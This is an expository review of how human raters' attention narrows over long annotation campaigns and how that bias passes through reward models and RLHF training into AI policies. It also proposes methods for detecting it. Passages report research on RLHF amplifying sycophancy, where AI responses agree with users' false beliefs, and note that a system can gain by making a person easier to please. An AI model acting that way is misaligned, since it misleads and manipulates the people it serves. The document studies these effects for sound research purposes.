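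Nobody told these participants whether they had chosen well. Orquin and colleagues suggest that people get feedback by monitoring how much effort a decision takes and how confident they feel about it.

Gaze narrowed, but decision weights apparently did not. The researchers split the 48 choices into three blocks and estimated each person's weights in each block. On average, only the weight on brand changed, between the first block and the second. They could have missed a good deal, though, because sixteen choices give only a rough estimate of six weights. And because they tested whether the average change differed from zero, opposite shifts would have cancelled out, for example if some people shifted weight from price to flavour and others from flavour to price.

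This result fits poorly with the earlier prediction that conspicuous features such as length would attract a rater's attention. In the yoghurt study, attention moved towards what people already cared about, and if anything the layout mattered less over time. A rater who cares about accuracy might therefore increasingly look for errors and ignore the headings. But reading a yoghurt's fat content takes a fraction of a second, while checking a citation can take a minute. The study doesn't show whether people keep attending to an important attribute when it takes that long to check.

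### Do extra questions make answers less useful?

If people simplify as they go, their later answers may be less informative about what they want in other situations. Li, Krefeld-Schwalb and colleagues tested this in four studies, reported in *The More You Ask, the Less You Get*. They also cite a 1996 paper by Richard Johnson and Bryan Orme, who found that brand lost importance relative to price as people answered more conjoint questions.

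In one study, 300 online workers made 32 choices between a smaller sum of money soon and a larger sum later. They used the mouse to open four boxes that hid the two amounts and two delays. They opened boxes an average of 8.9 times on the first choice and 4.9 times on the last. Much of this drop could be due to people reopening the same boxes less often.

A better sign of a changed strategy is the order in which people opened the boxes. They increasingly compared one amount with the other, or one delay with the other, instead of taking in each offer as a whole. Over the first 16 questions, participants who saw delays in hours came to compare delays more, while those who saw the same delays in days came to compare amounts more. The differences between the two formats were small, but they suggest that details of an interface could influence which feature a rater comes to rely on. For example,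 showing a word count beside each response might make length easier to compare.

Participants answered two slightly different versions of each question, and their answers were as consistent on later questions as on earlier ones. Although they searched differently as the questions went on, their choices did not become more random.

Li and colleagues reanalysed eye-tracking data from 70 people who made 20 choices, each between four laptops with six attributes. Participants viewed 77% of the information on the first question and 61% on the last. As the questions went on, they concentrated on fewer attributes, and the estimated weights they gave the attributes became more uneven. The researchers then used the weights to predict a separate choice among six laptops. Predictions were best when based on only the first six answers for people who made this choice after the 20 questions, and the first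 three answers were enough for people who made it beforehand. Adding later answers made the predictions worse.

This study comes closest to showing that people give weight to fewer attributes as they look at fewer. Its main weakness is that everyone saw the same 20 questions in the same order. If the later questions happened to depend on only one or two attributes, people would have looked at fewer attributes even if repetition had no effect.

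The evidence on real behaviour is weaker than the paper's title implies. Researchers used 1,308 people's answers to up to 20 questions about taking money now or later to predict their answers to another set of such questions. The predictions were most accurate after seven to nine questions and then got worse. But when the researchers predicted self-reported habits, such as smoking and flossing, or the credit scores of 417 other people, accuracy levelled off after six or seven questions and did not clearly fall. The questions also became harder, because a program chose each one to be close to the person's point of indifference. Li and colleagues acknowledge that this may have added errors to the later answers.

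For annotation campaigns, the speed of these changes may matter more than their size. If raters adapt within their first ten or twenty comparisons, they produce nearly all of a campaign's labels after adapting. Comparing a rater's first week with her last would then miss most of the change, because it would have happened on the first morning.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

The conjoint studies each took place in one sitting. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, had people return over several days. In each session, participants saw 60 pairs of imaginary patients and chose which of the two should receive the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient:

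- number of dependent children
- years of life the transplant would add
- years on the waiting list
- hours per week the patient could work afterwards
- alcoholic drinks per day before diagnosis
- past violent crimes
- obesity level
- chance that the body would reject the kidney

The order of the features changed from pair to pair, so a habit of reading only the top rows would not have favoured any one feature.

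Sessions lasted about 22 minutes and were usually about two days apart. A participant who attended all five made 300 choices in just over eight days, slightly fewer than the 350 comparisons a rater might complete in a week.

Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. On average, people departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the pair involved more trade-offs.

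To measure how many features each person used, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the person's 60 choices from each session. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide a model's predictions among its inputs, and converted these into shares of importance that add up to 1. They measured the spread of these shares with entropy, as Castro and colleagues did with their pigeons, but did not rescale it to a maximum of 1, so it runs from 0, when one feature has all the importance, to 2.08, when all eight count equally. Entropy is 1.97 if one feature has a share of 30% and the other seven have 10% each, and it falls to 1.67 if the leading feature's share rises to 50% and the others split the rest evenly.

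The analysis covers the 404 people who completed at least three sessions. Keswani and colleagues split them at the median twice, once by how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and once by how well the models from successive sessions agreed with each other. In the table, r is the correlation between session number and entropy, so a negative value means people relied on fewer features over time.

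| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | People | Entropy over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Fell (r = −0.23) |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Fell (r = −0.19) |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | No clear change (r = −0.08) |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Stayed high |

Among people with stable answers, the most important feature gained importance over the sessions. Among those of them whose models were unstable, the second most important feature lost some importance. Among people with unstable answers, the importance of both features barely changed.

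Almost half of the participants belonged to groups whose decision weights narrowed on average, but the trend was weak. A correlation of −0.23 means that session number accounts for about 5% of the variation in entropy, and the weights of many people in those groups may not have narrowed at all.

The narrowing appeared among the most consistent people, so an employer that checked raters by repeating items would have ranked them at the top. Asking them how they decided might not have revealed the narrowing. At the end of the fifth session, participants scored how much each feature had influenced them. The scores matched the choices least well among people with stable answers, who used few features but described more as relevant. The difference between groups was only borderline significant, and it did not appear when people ranked the features or described their strategy in words.

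Keswani and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling entropy. People may have grown mentally tired and saved effort by considering only what mattered most to them. Or they may have started without firm views and formed them by choosing, in which case the later, simpler pattern reflects their considered judgement. The choices alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right, but the answer affects whether a developer should trust the early or the late labels.

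### How far to trust the falling entropy

Of the study's 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 of these completed three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. The later sessions therefore include a smaller and perhaps different set of people. If participants who used few features found the task easier and were more likely to return, average entropy could fall even if no individual changed. Comparing the first and last sessions of the 132 people who finished would rule this out.

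Attendance may also have affected the grouping. The score for agreement between models is a sum over pairs of successive sessions, so a person with five sessions has four values to add up, while a person with three has two. Unless the researchers corrected for this, people who attended more sessions would have looked more stable for that reason alone.

Another problem is that the groups and the entropy come from the same choices. Sixty choices are few for estimating eight weights, and the errors don't cancel in the entropy formula because it uses only the size of each weight, not its sign. A feature that a person never uses will still get a small weight by chance, and seven such features together can make the person seem to have a broad set of concerns.

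A rough calculation shows how large this effect could be. Suppose a participant cares only about the years of life gained, so her true entropy is 0 in every session. In the first session she applies this rule loosely, which might correspond to a weight of 1.5 on life years if each feature is scaled to have the same spread. With 60 choices, each of the other seven features would get a weight of around 0.25 in either direction by chance, and her measured entropy would be about 1.6. By the last session she applies the same rule more firmly, with a weight of 3. Her measured entropy would then be about 1.4, so she would seem to have narrowed even though she used only life years throughout.

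People who became more consistent in this way would also tend to end up in the groups with stable answers, where entropy fell. The same cause could explain why their leading feature grew in importance, since importance is also a share of the total.

Random answering from fatigue can't explain the result, because it would spread the estimated weights more evenly and raise the entropy. The researchers also trained two kinds of neural network on each person's answers from one session and tested them on that person's later answers. For people whose answers and models were both stable, the error rate rose slightly as the predictions reached further ahead, in three of the four training sessions with each kind of network. This suggests that even these people's choices did change a little, but not that they came to rely on fewer features.

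The study's evidence of change in the least stable group needs similar caution. The researchers measured "model shift" by adding up the squared changes in importance weights from one session to the next, and found that it rose steeply over time (r = 0.74). But a running total of squares can never fall, and it would rise even for someone whose weights never changed, because each session's estimates contain new errors.

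On this evidence, some people may narrow their decision weights within about a week of repeated choices, but the effect is small and could be partly an artefact of the measure. A model that let each person's weights change gradually over all the sessions would use the data better than a separate fit for every 60 choices. Participants also had much less to gain from ignoring a fact than a rater has from skipping a fact-check, because all eight facts about each patient were shown on the screen in a few words.

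### Workers who stay accurate

Records of real annotation work seem to point the other way. In *A Glimpse Far into the Future*, Hata, Krishna and colleagues (2016) analysed nine million annotations from Amazon Mechanical Turk, where some people repeat the same small task for weeks or months. They found that the workers' quality was "extremely stable", contrary to claims that such workers tire or start doing the minimum, and that their work gets worse. Accuracy on a worker's first five tasks was enough to predict their long-run accuracy.

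Workers above the quality threshold for acceptance carried on as before, and those below it left the task. If raters of AI responses behave similarly, a pass mark on gold items would mainly determine who stays in a campaign and have less effect on what those raters check. Because struggling workers leave, a threshold can also make long-term workers look steadier than a typical recruit would be.

In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) looked for declines in accuracy within a single session. They used CIFAR-10H, a public dataset in which 2,571 online workers each sorted 200 small photographs into ten categories, such as frogs and trucks. Average accuracy was 94.9%. For 18 workers, or 0.7%, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points between the first hundred photographs and the second.

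These 18 people declined in different ways. One worker was almost perfect for about 120 photographs and then got steeply worse. Another fell to about 15% accuracy around the midpoint and then recovered completely. A few were close to guessing for most of the session, so they had probably never engaged with the task. Half of the group passed the dataset's attention checks.

Some drops of this size would occur by chance. If all 2,571 workers had a constant accuracy of 95%, one or two would still appear to fall by more than 10 points, and the scores of weaker workers vary more by chance. Counting the workers who improved by more than 10 points would help show how many of the declines were real. Either way, serious decline was rare, at least over 200 easy photographs.

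Performance may be less steady on harder work. Mou and colleagues also cite a 2020 study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which specificity, the share of healthy cases correctly cleared, fell from 83% in the early morning to 72% in the late morning. This drop doesn't necessarily show narrowing either, because a radiologist who became more willing to call something suspicious would clear fewer healthy cases even if she examined every image just as thoroughly.

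### How accuracy can hold steady while attention narrows

An accuracy score doesn't record which features a person used to reach an answer. Castro and colleagues' pigeons all passed 90% accuracy, though some relied on one circle and others on several. Someone sorting photographs of animals could likewise stop looking at the feet and recognise every frog by its colour, and her accuracy would fall only if some of the frogs had an unusual colour.

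The same applies to gold items. Suppose the more accurate response is always the right answer, and is also the longer one in 90% of the items. A rater who checks the facts but sometimes makes mistakes might get 92% of them right. If she stops checking and always picks the longer response, her score drops by only two points, to 90%.

Her employer would be very unlikely to notice the two-point drop. To have an 80% chance of detecting it by the usual statistical standard, the employer would need about 3,200 gold items from before the change and another 3,200 from after it. At seven gold items a week, collecting each set would take almost nine years. But if the longer response were the more accurate one in only half the pairs in a new batch, she would be right on 50% of those pairs, compared with 92% if she had kept checking.

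Narrowing could even raise her score. If her fact-checks had led her to the right answer only 85% of the time, perhaps because the subject was unfamiliar, judging by length instead would have raised her score by five points on the original items. A stable quality record can therefore rest on hundreds of thousands of labels from people who still check everything, people who have stopped, or a mixture of the two.

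## How narrowed attention changes the reward model and the trained policy

A rater who stops checking facts will produce some careless labels. Their effect on an AI system depends on how the developer pools the campaign's labels, fits a reward model to them and trains a policy on the reward model's scores. Nobody appears to have traced the effects of narrowed attention through these steps in a real campaign, but the mathematics of each step is known, and researchers have measured how some other biases pass through them.

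### Pooling early and late labels

Suppose a rater's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, but with decision weights that depend on the time t at which she makes each choice:

P_t(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁(t)d₁ + w₂(t)d₂ + …))

A standard reward model takes no account of t. For each kind of pair, it can learn only how often raters picked A over the whole campaign. If a share f of the labels comes from late in the campaign, that figure is

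P_pooled = (1 − f) × P_early + f × P_late

Suppose answer A is accurate and answer B is longer, so A differs from B by +1 on accuracy and −1 on length. Early in the campaign, raters give accuracy a weight of 2.0 and length a weight of 0.5. The weighted sum is 1.5, so they choose A 82% of the time. Later the weights are 0.4 and 1.0, so the sum is −0.6 and they choose A 35% of the time.

If three quarters of the labels are late, 47% of the pooled labels favor the accurate answer. To match that share, the reward model has to score the accurate answer 0.12 below the longer one, since ln(0.47 / 0.53) = −0.12, even though early raters clearly preferred the accurate answer. With these invented weights, the ranking reverses once late labels make up more than 69% of the pool.

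The table adds two other kinds of pair, with the same weights and the same share of late labels.

| Pair | Answer counted | Early | Late | Pooled | Score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One accurate, the other longer | Accurate | 82% | 35% | 47% | −0.12 |
| Only accuracy differs | Accurate | 88% | 60% | 67% | 0.70 |
| Only length differs | Longer | 62% | 73% | 70% | 0.87 |

No single set of scores can reproduce all three rows of pooled figures, so the reward model can only approximate them. According to the last two rows, accuracy is worth 0.70 and length 0.87, so the accurate answer should score about 0.16 below the longer one, but in the first row the gap is only 0.12.

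*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, and gives the date of the comparison as an example. The paper proves that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, the reward model combines conflicting preferences by ranking responses by their Borda count, which is a response's average chance of beating the others. The Borda count depends on how often raters prefer a response, not on how much is at stake. If early raters reject an answer because it contains a dangerous error, and late raters mildly prefer it for its layout, the ranking follows the larger group.

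A reward model can rank responses wrongly even if most raters choose the better response in every pair. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) showed this with three responses, where A is better than B and B is better than C. With one version of Xing's numbers, raters choose A over B 60% of the time. They also choose A over C 60% of the time, but they choose B over C 88% of the time, because C's faults are easy to see beside B but not beside A. A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, so the reward model ranks B first.

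Xing looked for such inconsistency in 15,001 votes from Arena. Circular preferences (A over B, B over C, but C over A) made up 4.2% of the variation between pairs of chatbots, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance. The excess is small but statistically significant. It doesn't show that attention was the cause, because combining votes from many people and many kinds of prompt can also produce circular preferences.

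*SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that reward models absorb the features people choose by. It compared two versions of an open reward model, one of which had also trained on HH-RLHF, using responses that an AI model had labelled for 19 features. With other features equal, harmless text scored 0.85 points lower than harmful text before the HH-RLHF training and 2.09 points higher after it. The score advantage for eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points, so training on people's choices doesn't always strengthen a preference for style.

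The later version still scored the rejected response higher in 26% of pairs. Some of the human labels may have been doubtful, because the AI model agreed with them in only 34% of the pairs both versions got "wrong". A reward model trained on many kinds of pair is therefore more likely to learn a shift that recurs across thousands of labels than to copy every careless one.

### Why more labels don't help

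Random mistakes tend to cancel out in a large dataset, but a shift in one direction doesn't. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out a simple model of the difference. They are concerned with raters whose judgement changes under distress, but the same algebra applies to attention. If a share f of the labels comes from raters in the changed state, and the change moves their choices by δ, the pooled probability is

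p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the probability without the change. In the example above, p₀ is 0.82, f is 0.75 and δ is −0.46, so the pooled probability falls by 0.35. It falls by the same amount with a thousand labels or a million.

Raters who share an employer, an interface and a time limit may also influence the labels in similar ways, so that each extra rater adds less information. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk estimate this loss with a standard formula from survey research:

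effective number of raters = N / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, each under the same conditions, and judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the raters provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the estimate less precise but leaves the average shift unchanged. These numbers are illustrative, and no one has directly measured this correlation among raters of AI responses.

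Checking whether raters agree wouldn't remove a shift they share. But the effect on the reward model depends heavily on whether they do share it. Suppose half of the late raters in the example had instead narrowed towards accuracy, with a weight of 2.5 on accuracy and none on length. They would choose the accurate answer 92% of the time, and the pooled figure would rise from 47% to 68%. The reward model would then still rank the accurate answer first, even though the late raters would all have narrowed their attention.

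Little evidence shows whether raters drift together. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), three people labelled the sentiment of texts in successive batches. The average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, though the trend was weak for one annotator. Longer runs may indicate inattention, but they don't show which features the annotators had stopped using. By contrast, the photograph sorters Mou and colleagues studied got worse at different times and in different ways.

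More labels can help if raters pay less attention to a feature but still tend to favor the response that does better on it. Suppose two responses differ only in accuracy, and a developer wants at most a 5% risk of picking the wrong one. By Xing's formula, the developer needs at least 2 independent labels if raters give accuracy a weight of 2.0 and at least 21 if the weight is 0.4, while no number of labels is enough if the weight is zero.

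### How training enlarges a small difference

When developers train a policy, they usually penalise it for departing too far from the model it started as. The strength of this penalty, λ, determines how much a difference in score matters. If training works perfectly, the odds that the policy gives one answer instead of another change as follows:

new odds = starting odds × e^(score difference / λ)

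With a score difference of −0.12 and a penalty strength of 0.1, the odds of the accurate answer are multiplied by e^−1.2, or about 0.30. If the starting model was equally likely to give either answer, the trained policy gives the accurate one 23% of the time, compared with 47% at a penalty strength of 1. The reward model's tiny preference for the longer answer therefore becomes a strong one in the trained policy only if the developer sets the penalty low enough.

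Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed this step for a policy that gives many different responses. They were interested in responses that agree with a user's false belief, but their result holds for any feature a response either has or lacks. If a share p of the starting model's responses has the feature, training changes that share by

p × (1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀) / Z

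M₁ is the average of e^(score / λ) among responses with the feature, M₀ is the average among those without it, and Z is the average for all responses. The feature becomes more common if M₁ is larger than M₀.

Narrowing does less damage when the starting model rarely varies its answer, because p × (1 − p) is then small. In the example, training cuts the accurate answer's share from 50% to 23%. If the starting model had given that answer 95% of the time, the share would fall only to 85%. Narrowing should therefore do the most harm on questions the starting model gets right about half the time.

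Training can also make a feature more common even when responses with it score worse on average. Suppose all accurate responses score 1.0, while nine in ten inaccurate ones score 0.5 and the tenth, which is exceptionally long, scores 2.0. The inaccurate responses average 0.65. With a penalty strength of 1, training makes them less common. With a strength of 0.1, training favors the few that score 2.0 so strongly that most responses end up inaccurate.

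A few strong rejections of inaccurate answers can outweigh many weak preferences for them. According to Shapira and colleagues, the reward model's average preference depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices. Suppose raters pick the inaccurate answer 55% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but in the tenth the error is glaring and they reject that answer 99% of the time. The average log-odds is 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.28, so the inaccurate answers score lower on average. If raters stop checking details but still notice obvious errors, the reward model may therefore still favor accuracy on average.

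To test their analysis, Shapira and colleagues wrote prompts in which the user suggested a false answer or challenged a correct one. For each prompt they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. Public reward models gave the agreeing responses a higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several responses to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more responses led to more agreement on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and to less on the others. So the direction of a bias in the scores can predict how behaviour changes, though the researchers didn't trace the bias to particular raters.

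They also derived the smallest correction that stops training from making the unwanted feature more common. In the worked example, the developer would subtract 0.12 from the longer answer's score. This keeps the accurate answer as common as it was in the starting model, but doesn't restore the early raters' strong preference for it. Even if the developer removed all credit for length, the reward model would still value accuracy at 0.70, as learned from the pooled labels, compared with 2.0 from the early labels alone.

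### When the reward omits a feature altogether

If raters stopped using a feature completely, the reward model might give it no value at all. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved what happens to an omitted attribute under four assumptions:

- People value every attribute, and more of it is always better.
- Resources are limited, so the system can't keep raising one attribute without eventually lowering another.
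- The reward depends on only some of the attributes and always increases with them.
- The system pursues this fixed reward as far as it can.

Their first theorem is that if such a system settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that is included.

The minimum might be tolerable, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which the result becomes worse than any given level. The minimum of an omitted attribute must be low enough, and, for any given level, the states that are both possible and at least that good must form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, the second condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it impossible or undesirable.

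Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a recommendation system whose designers value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the community's well-being. The squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. If the amounts are equal, each is 5 and the total value is 20. If the reward includes only revenue and engagement, the system raises those to about 7.1 each. If no amount can be negative, diversity and well-being fall to zero, and the total value drops to about 14.1.

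The theorems apply only loosely to raters. A policy can often improve its layout without making its facts worse, so the two may not compete. Training also stops before the policy fully maximizes the reward, partly because of the penalty for departing from the starting model. Even a small weight on accuracy gives it some protection. With only accuracy and length, the same limit of 100, and the late raters' weights of 0.4 for accuracy and 1.0 for length, the best-scoring combination has 3.7 units of accuracy and 9.3 of length.

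Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found a remedy. If people keep changing the reward to include whichever attributes matter most at the moment, and the system moves in small steps without wasting resources, each step can make things better. In a campaign, raters would have to weigh accuracy more heavily once it begins to fall. Raters with learned inattention may fail to do so because they have stopped looking at it.

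### The loop between policy and rater

Developers often collect new labels on responses from the latest policy. If raters reward length, the next policy produces longer answers, and raters then compare those.

Suppose half of a policy's answers are long, and raters comparing random pairs choose a long answer over a short one 73% of the time, which corresponds to a weight of 1.0. The developer then trains the next policy to produce long answers as often as they appeared among the winners, and repeats the process.

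| Round | Answers that are long | Pairs that differ in length |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 62% | 47% |
| 2 | 72% | 40% |
| 3 | 82% | 30% |
| 4 | 89% | 20% |
| 5 | 93% | 13% |

The raters' preference for length never changes, but it affects fewer and fewer choices because most pairs now contain two long answers.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. They studied models that train repeatedly on whichever of their own outputs people select, as can happen when users of an image generator pick their favourite picture. In each round, the average reward (on an exponential scale) rises by at least an amount proportional to the reward's variance. Eventually all the outputs have the highest reward available, so the variance disappears.

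They also found that if people choose from a very large number of outputs each time, t rounds of selection have the same effect as one round of ordinary reward training with a penalty strength of 1/t. Ten rounds would match the penalty strength of 0.1 in the worked example, so repeated mild selection can produce the same bias as one round of aggressive training.

Once responses no longer differ in length, raters have to choose by something else. In the example, late raters still give accuracy a weight of 0.4, so they would pick the accurate answer in 60% of pairs that differ only in accuracy. The loop would then start to reward accuracy, though much more weakly than the early raters did. But a rater who has stopped checking facts may turn instead to the next feature she can judge at a glance, such as layout. The policy would learn that too, and the process could repeat with confident tone.

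Her attention to facts might also recover, slowly under Mackintosh's rule, or sooner under Pearce and Hall's if verdicts became hard to predict.

The developer might misread this stage, because raters may split almost evenly between two responses either when the responses are equally good or when they differ in a way the raters don't notice. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because close" and the second "hard because hidden". In both cases, a standard reward model gives the two responses nearly equal scores.

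This loop does not have to run to completion. Ferbach and colleagues found that, assuming people's preferences stay fixed, mixing in data from a fixed source each round keeps the model from drifting without limit. By analogy, a developer could keep some variety by including responses from older or unrelated models in each batch. Responses would still differ in length, but they would also differ in features that the latest policy had lost.

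### When narrowing does no harm

The worked example assumes that accuracy matters and that raters are wrong to neglect it. But some of the features raters stop noticing may be irrelevant. Suppose new raters favour responses that open with a friendly greeting, although the guidelines tell them to ignore greetings. If they later stop noticing greetings, this narrowing of attention improves their labels.

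Raters also do no harm when they stop checking a feature that never varies, such as spelling in a campaign where no response has a spelling mistake. The reward model would learn nothing about spelling even if raters checked every word, so the policy's spelling depends on its earlier training.

Late choices may also reflect people's preferences more accurately than early ones. The kidney study by Keswani and colleagues did not establish whether its participants had grown tired or had worked out what they thought. A rater who has compared hundreds of explanations could likewise decide that examples matter and headings don't.

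This defence doesn't apply equally to every feature, though. A rater can reasonably stop caring whether an answer uses bullet points, but whether a date is correct doesn't depend on her preferences. If the task asks for correct answers, a settled preference doesn't justify ignoring factual errors.

### Which labels should count

Early labels may be better because raters have recently read the guidelines and haven't yet learned what they can skip. But new raters make beginners' mistakes, and buyers of human data often discard much of the first batch while they settle the instructions. Late labels come from people with more practice, some of whom may have stopped checking. Even within one session, the best work can come in the middle. One of the photograph sorters in the data used by Mou and colleagues improved over the first trials, was nearly perfect for most of the session, and then declined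 before partly recovering.

Some training methods favour late labels. In *Right Now, Wrong Then*, Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024) adapted direct preference optimization to preferences that change over time. Their method multiplies a label's influence by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step back in time. On data with a simulated change in preferences, it did better than methods that ignore when labels were given. However, they assumed the latest preferences were the right ones.

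If the change is narrowing, discounting the early labels in this way makes the problem worse. Suppose the campaign in the worked example has four equal periods, the first early and the other three late, and γ is 0.5. The early labels' share of the total influence falls from 25% to about 7%, and the accurate answer's score falls from 0.12 below the longer one's to 0.47 below. Discounting the late labels in the same way instead would reverse the ranking, with the pooled choice favouring the accurate answer by 60% to 40%.

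*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences an AI system should serve. All eight have flaws. A system that serves the person's initial preferences can lock them in, even if the person would later have rejected them. One that serves whatever the person prefers at each moment can gain by making the person easier to please. Some of the other approaches are so cautious that the system would often do nothing. The paper's examples concern users, but a policy that gives raters mostly long answers throughout a campaign could also affect what they attend to.

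A developer could instead adjust how far to trust each rater. According to a review, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a common method gives each rater a single number for how closely their choices follow the reward. This can't represent narrowing, because the number multiplies all of a rater's weights equally. An early rater who weights accuracy four times as heavily as length would still do so after any adjustment, while the late raters in the example weight length more heavily than accuracy. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes adjusting trust for individual comparisons, which could reduce the influence of careless choices if the developer can identify them.

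Another option is to keep the disagreement visible by estimating a range of possible scores for each response instead of a single score, as Siththaranjan and colleagues propose. On data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, their method detected the conflict without data on who had judged what. In a campaign with narrowing, it might reveal that raters disagree about long, inaccurate answers, but it wouldn't show which group to believe.

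How designers should treat late labels depends on what the labels are for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for raters: extending the designers' judgement to new cases, providing evidence about facts or public opinion, and representing the public with some authority to decide. If raters are extending the designers' judgement, the designers can discard any labels, early or late, that depart from it. If the labels are evidence about facts, those from raters who checked the facts should count most. If raters represent the public, designers can't discard a late preference just because they dislike it, though most paid raters aren't a representative sample.

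Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate dimensions and choosing the appropriate role for each. This suggests that if raters' attention narrows during a campaign, using one cut-off date for all labels would be a mistake. A developer might trust late choices about tone, since raters may have settled on what they like, but have someone recheck the facts before using the same choices as evidence of accuracy.

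## Separating narrowing from fatigue and other changes in the labels

Suppose a developer notices that raters picked the longer response in 61% of pairs in the first month of a campaign and in 76% in the fourth. If the raters have stopped checking facts, the developer might discard the later months' labels. If they skip checks only late in each shift, when they are tired, the developer might shorten the shifts. If a new version of the policy writes longer answers that are more accurate, the developer might do nothing.

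Ordinary records can help tell these cases apart if they show who rated each pair and when, which response was on the left, and which one the rater chose. Nobody appears to have published an analysis that uses records from a real annotation campaign in this way. But researchers who study animals' decisions have developed a suitable method, and exam boards have long monitored their markers for similar changes.

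### Letting the weights change over time

Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's weights separately for every 60 choices, which made the estimates noisy. Roy, Bak and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting the dynamics of behavior in sensory decision-making experiments*, introduced a program called PsyTrack that uses all of a subject's choices at once and lets the weights change a little after each one. For a rater who sees two responses side by side, the model adds an intercept, b, to the choice formula with changing weights:

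P_t(left chosen) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b(t) + w₁(t)d₁ + w₂(t)d₂ + …))

The intercept is the rater's preference for the left side whatever the responses contain, and each d is now the left response's value minus the right's. After each comparison, every weight takes a small random step:

w(t + 1) = w(t) + ε, where ε has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ

Each weight has its own σ, which determines how fast the weight can change. If σ is 0.02, the typical change over 2,500 comparisons is 0.02 × √2,500 = 1.0. If every σ is zero, the model becomes an ordinary logistic regression with fixed weights.

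With five features, the program has to estimate five weights and an intercept for every single choice. It can do so only because the steps are small. It looks for the weights that maximise

Σ log P(choice) − Σ (w(t + 1) − w(t))² / 2σ²

where the second sum covers all the weights. The first part is larger when the weights make the rater's actual choices more probable, and the second part penalises weights that jump around. The program also estimates each σ from the data, by finding the values that best explain the whole sequence of choices.

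The features have to be coded before the model is fitted. Movva and colleagues' method finds many of them automatically and tests its description of each one. A language model reads up to 300 new pairs and judges which response has more of the described feature, and the researchers keep the feature only if these judgements match its measured values better than chance. The method is unlikely to detect whether a response is correct, so fact-checkers or an AI judge that can open sources would have to code accuracy separately.

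The analyst should keep each feature on the same scale for the whole campaign. Suppose two responses typically differ by 100 words at first and by 50 words later, and the rater's weight on length is always 0.01 per word. If the analyst rescales each month's data to have the same spread, the rater's weight will seem to fall from 1.0 to 0.5.

The last step is to turn the sizes of the weights into shares and calculate their entropy, as in the studies of pigeons and kidney patients. Because noise alone can change the entropy, the analyst should also simulate a rater whose weights never change labeling the same pairs, and fit the same model to the simulated labels. A real fall in entropy should be larger than the falls in these simulations.

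### What the method has shown in animals

Roy and colleagues first tested PsyTrack on 5,000 simulated choices with four changing weights, and it recovered the weights closely. They then applied it to mice that turned a wheel to show whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen. One mouse performed no better than chance for nine sessions, but its weights fluctuated throughout, so its strategy was changing. In the tenth session its weights on the left and right patterns began to separate, and by the sixteenth it was right about 80% of the time.

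The average weights of all the mice changed smoothly, but individual mice followed very different paths, as the pigeons had.

Weights can also shift when performance is fairly steady. In *Sensory and Choice Responses in MT Distinct from Motion Encoding*, subjects judging moving displays came to give more weight to whichever part of the display usually carried the strongest motion, though their overall performance stayed broadly stable.

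The method's main weakness is that it smooths over sudden changes. If an employer halves the time limit on a Monday, the estimated weight on accuracy may start to fall the week before. Roy and colleagues saw a similar illusion when one of their mice seemed to anticipate changes in the task. Their partial solution is to allow larger steps between sessions than within them. An analyst could also allow larger steps on the dates when new guidelines or time limits take effect.

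Each estimate from one rater is nearly the same as the one before, so thousands of them can't be treated as thousands of independent observations. *Noise-induced hearing loss delays auditory learning* applied PsyTrack to 94,871 choices but reduced each animal's record to a starting value, averaged over its first 200 trials, and a final value, averaged over its last session. The statistical tests then compared animals. A developer with 40 raters would likewise have 40 changes to test, however many labels the raters produced.

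### A small worked case

Suppose a rater's choices depend on accuracy (with a weight of 1.2), coverage of the request (0.8) and length (0.6), and the rater has no preference for either side. The table shows what three changes would do. The side bias is an intercept of 0.8 in favour of the left, and the percentages for this change are averages over both positions.

| | Weights (accuracy, coverage, length) | Sum of weights | Entropy (0 to 1) | Picks the accurate response when only accuracy differs | Picks the longer response when only length differs |
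|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.2, 0.8, 0.6 | 2.6 | 0.96 | 77% | 65% |
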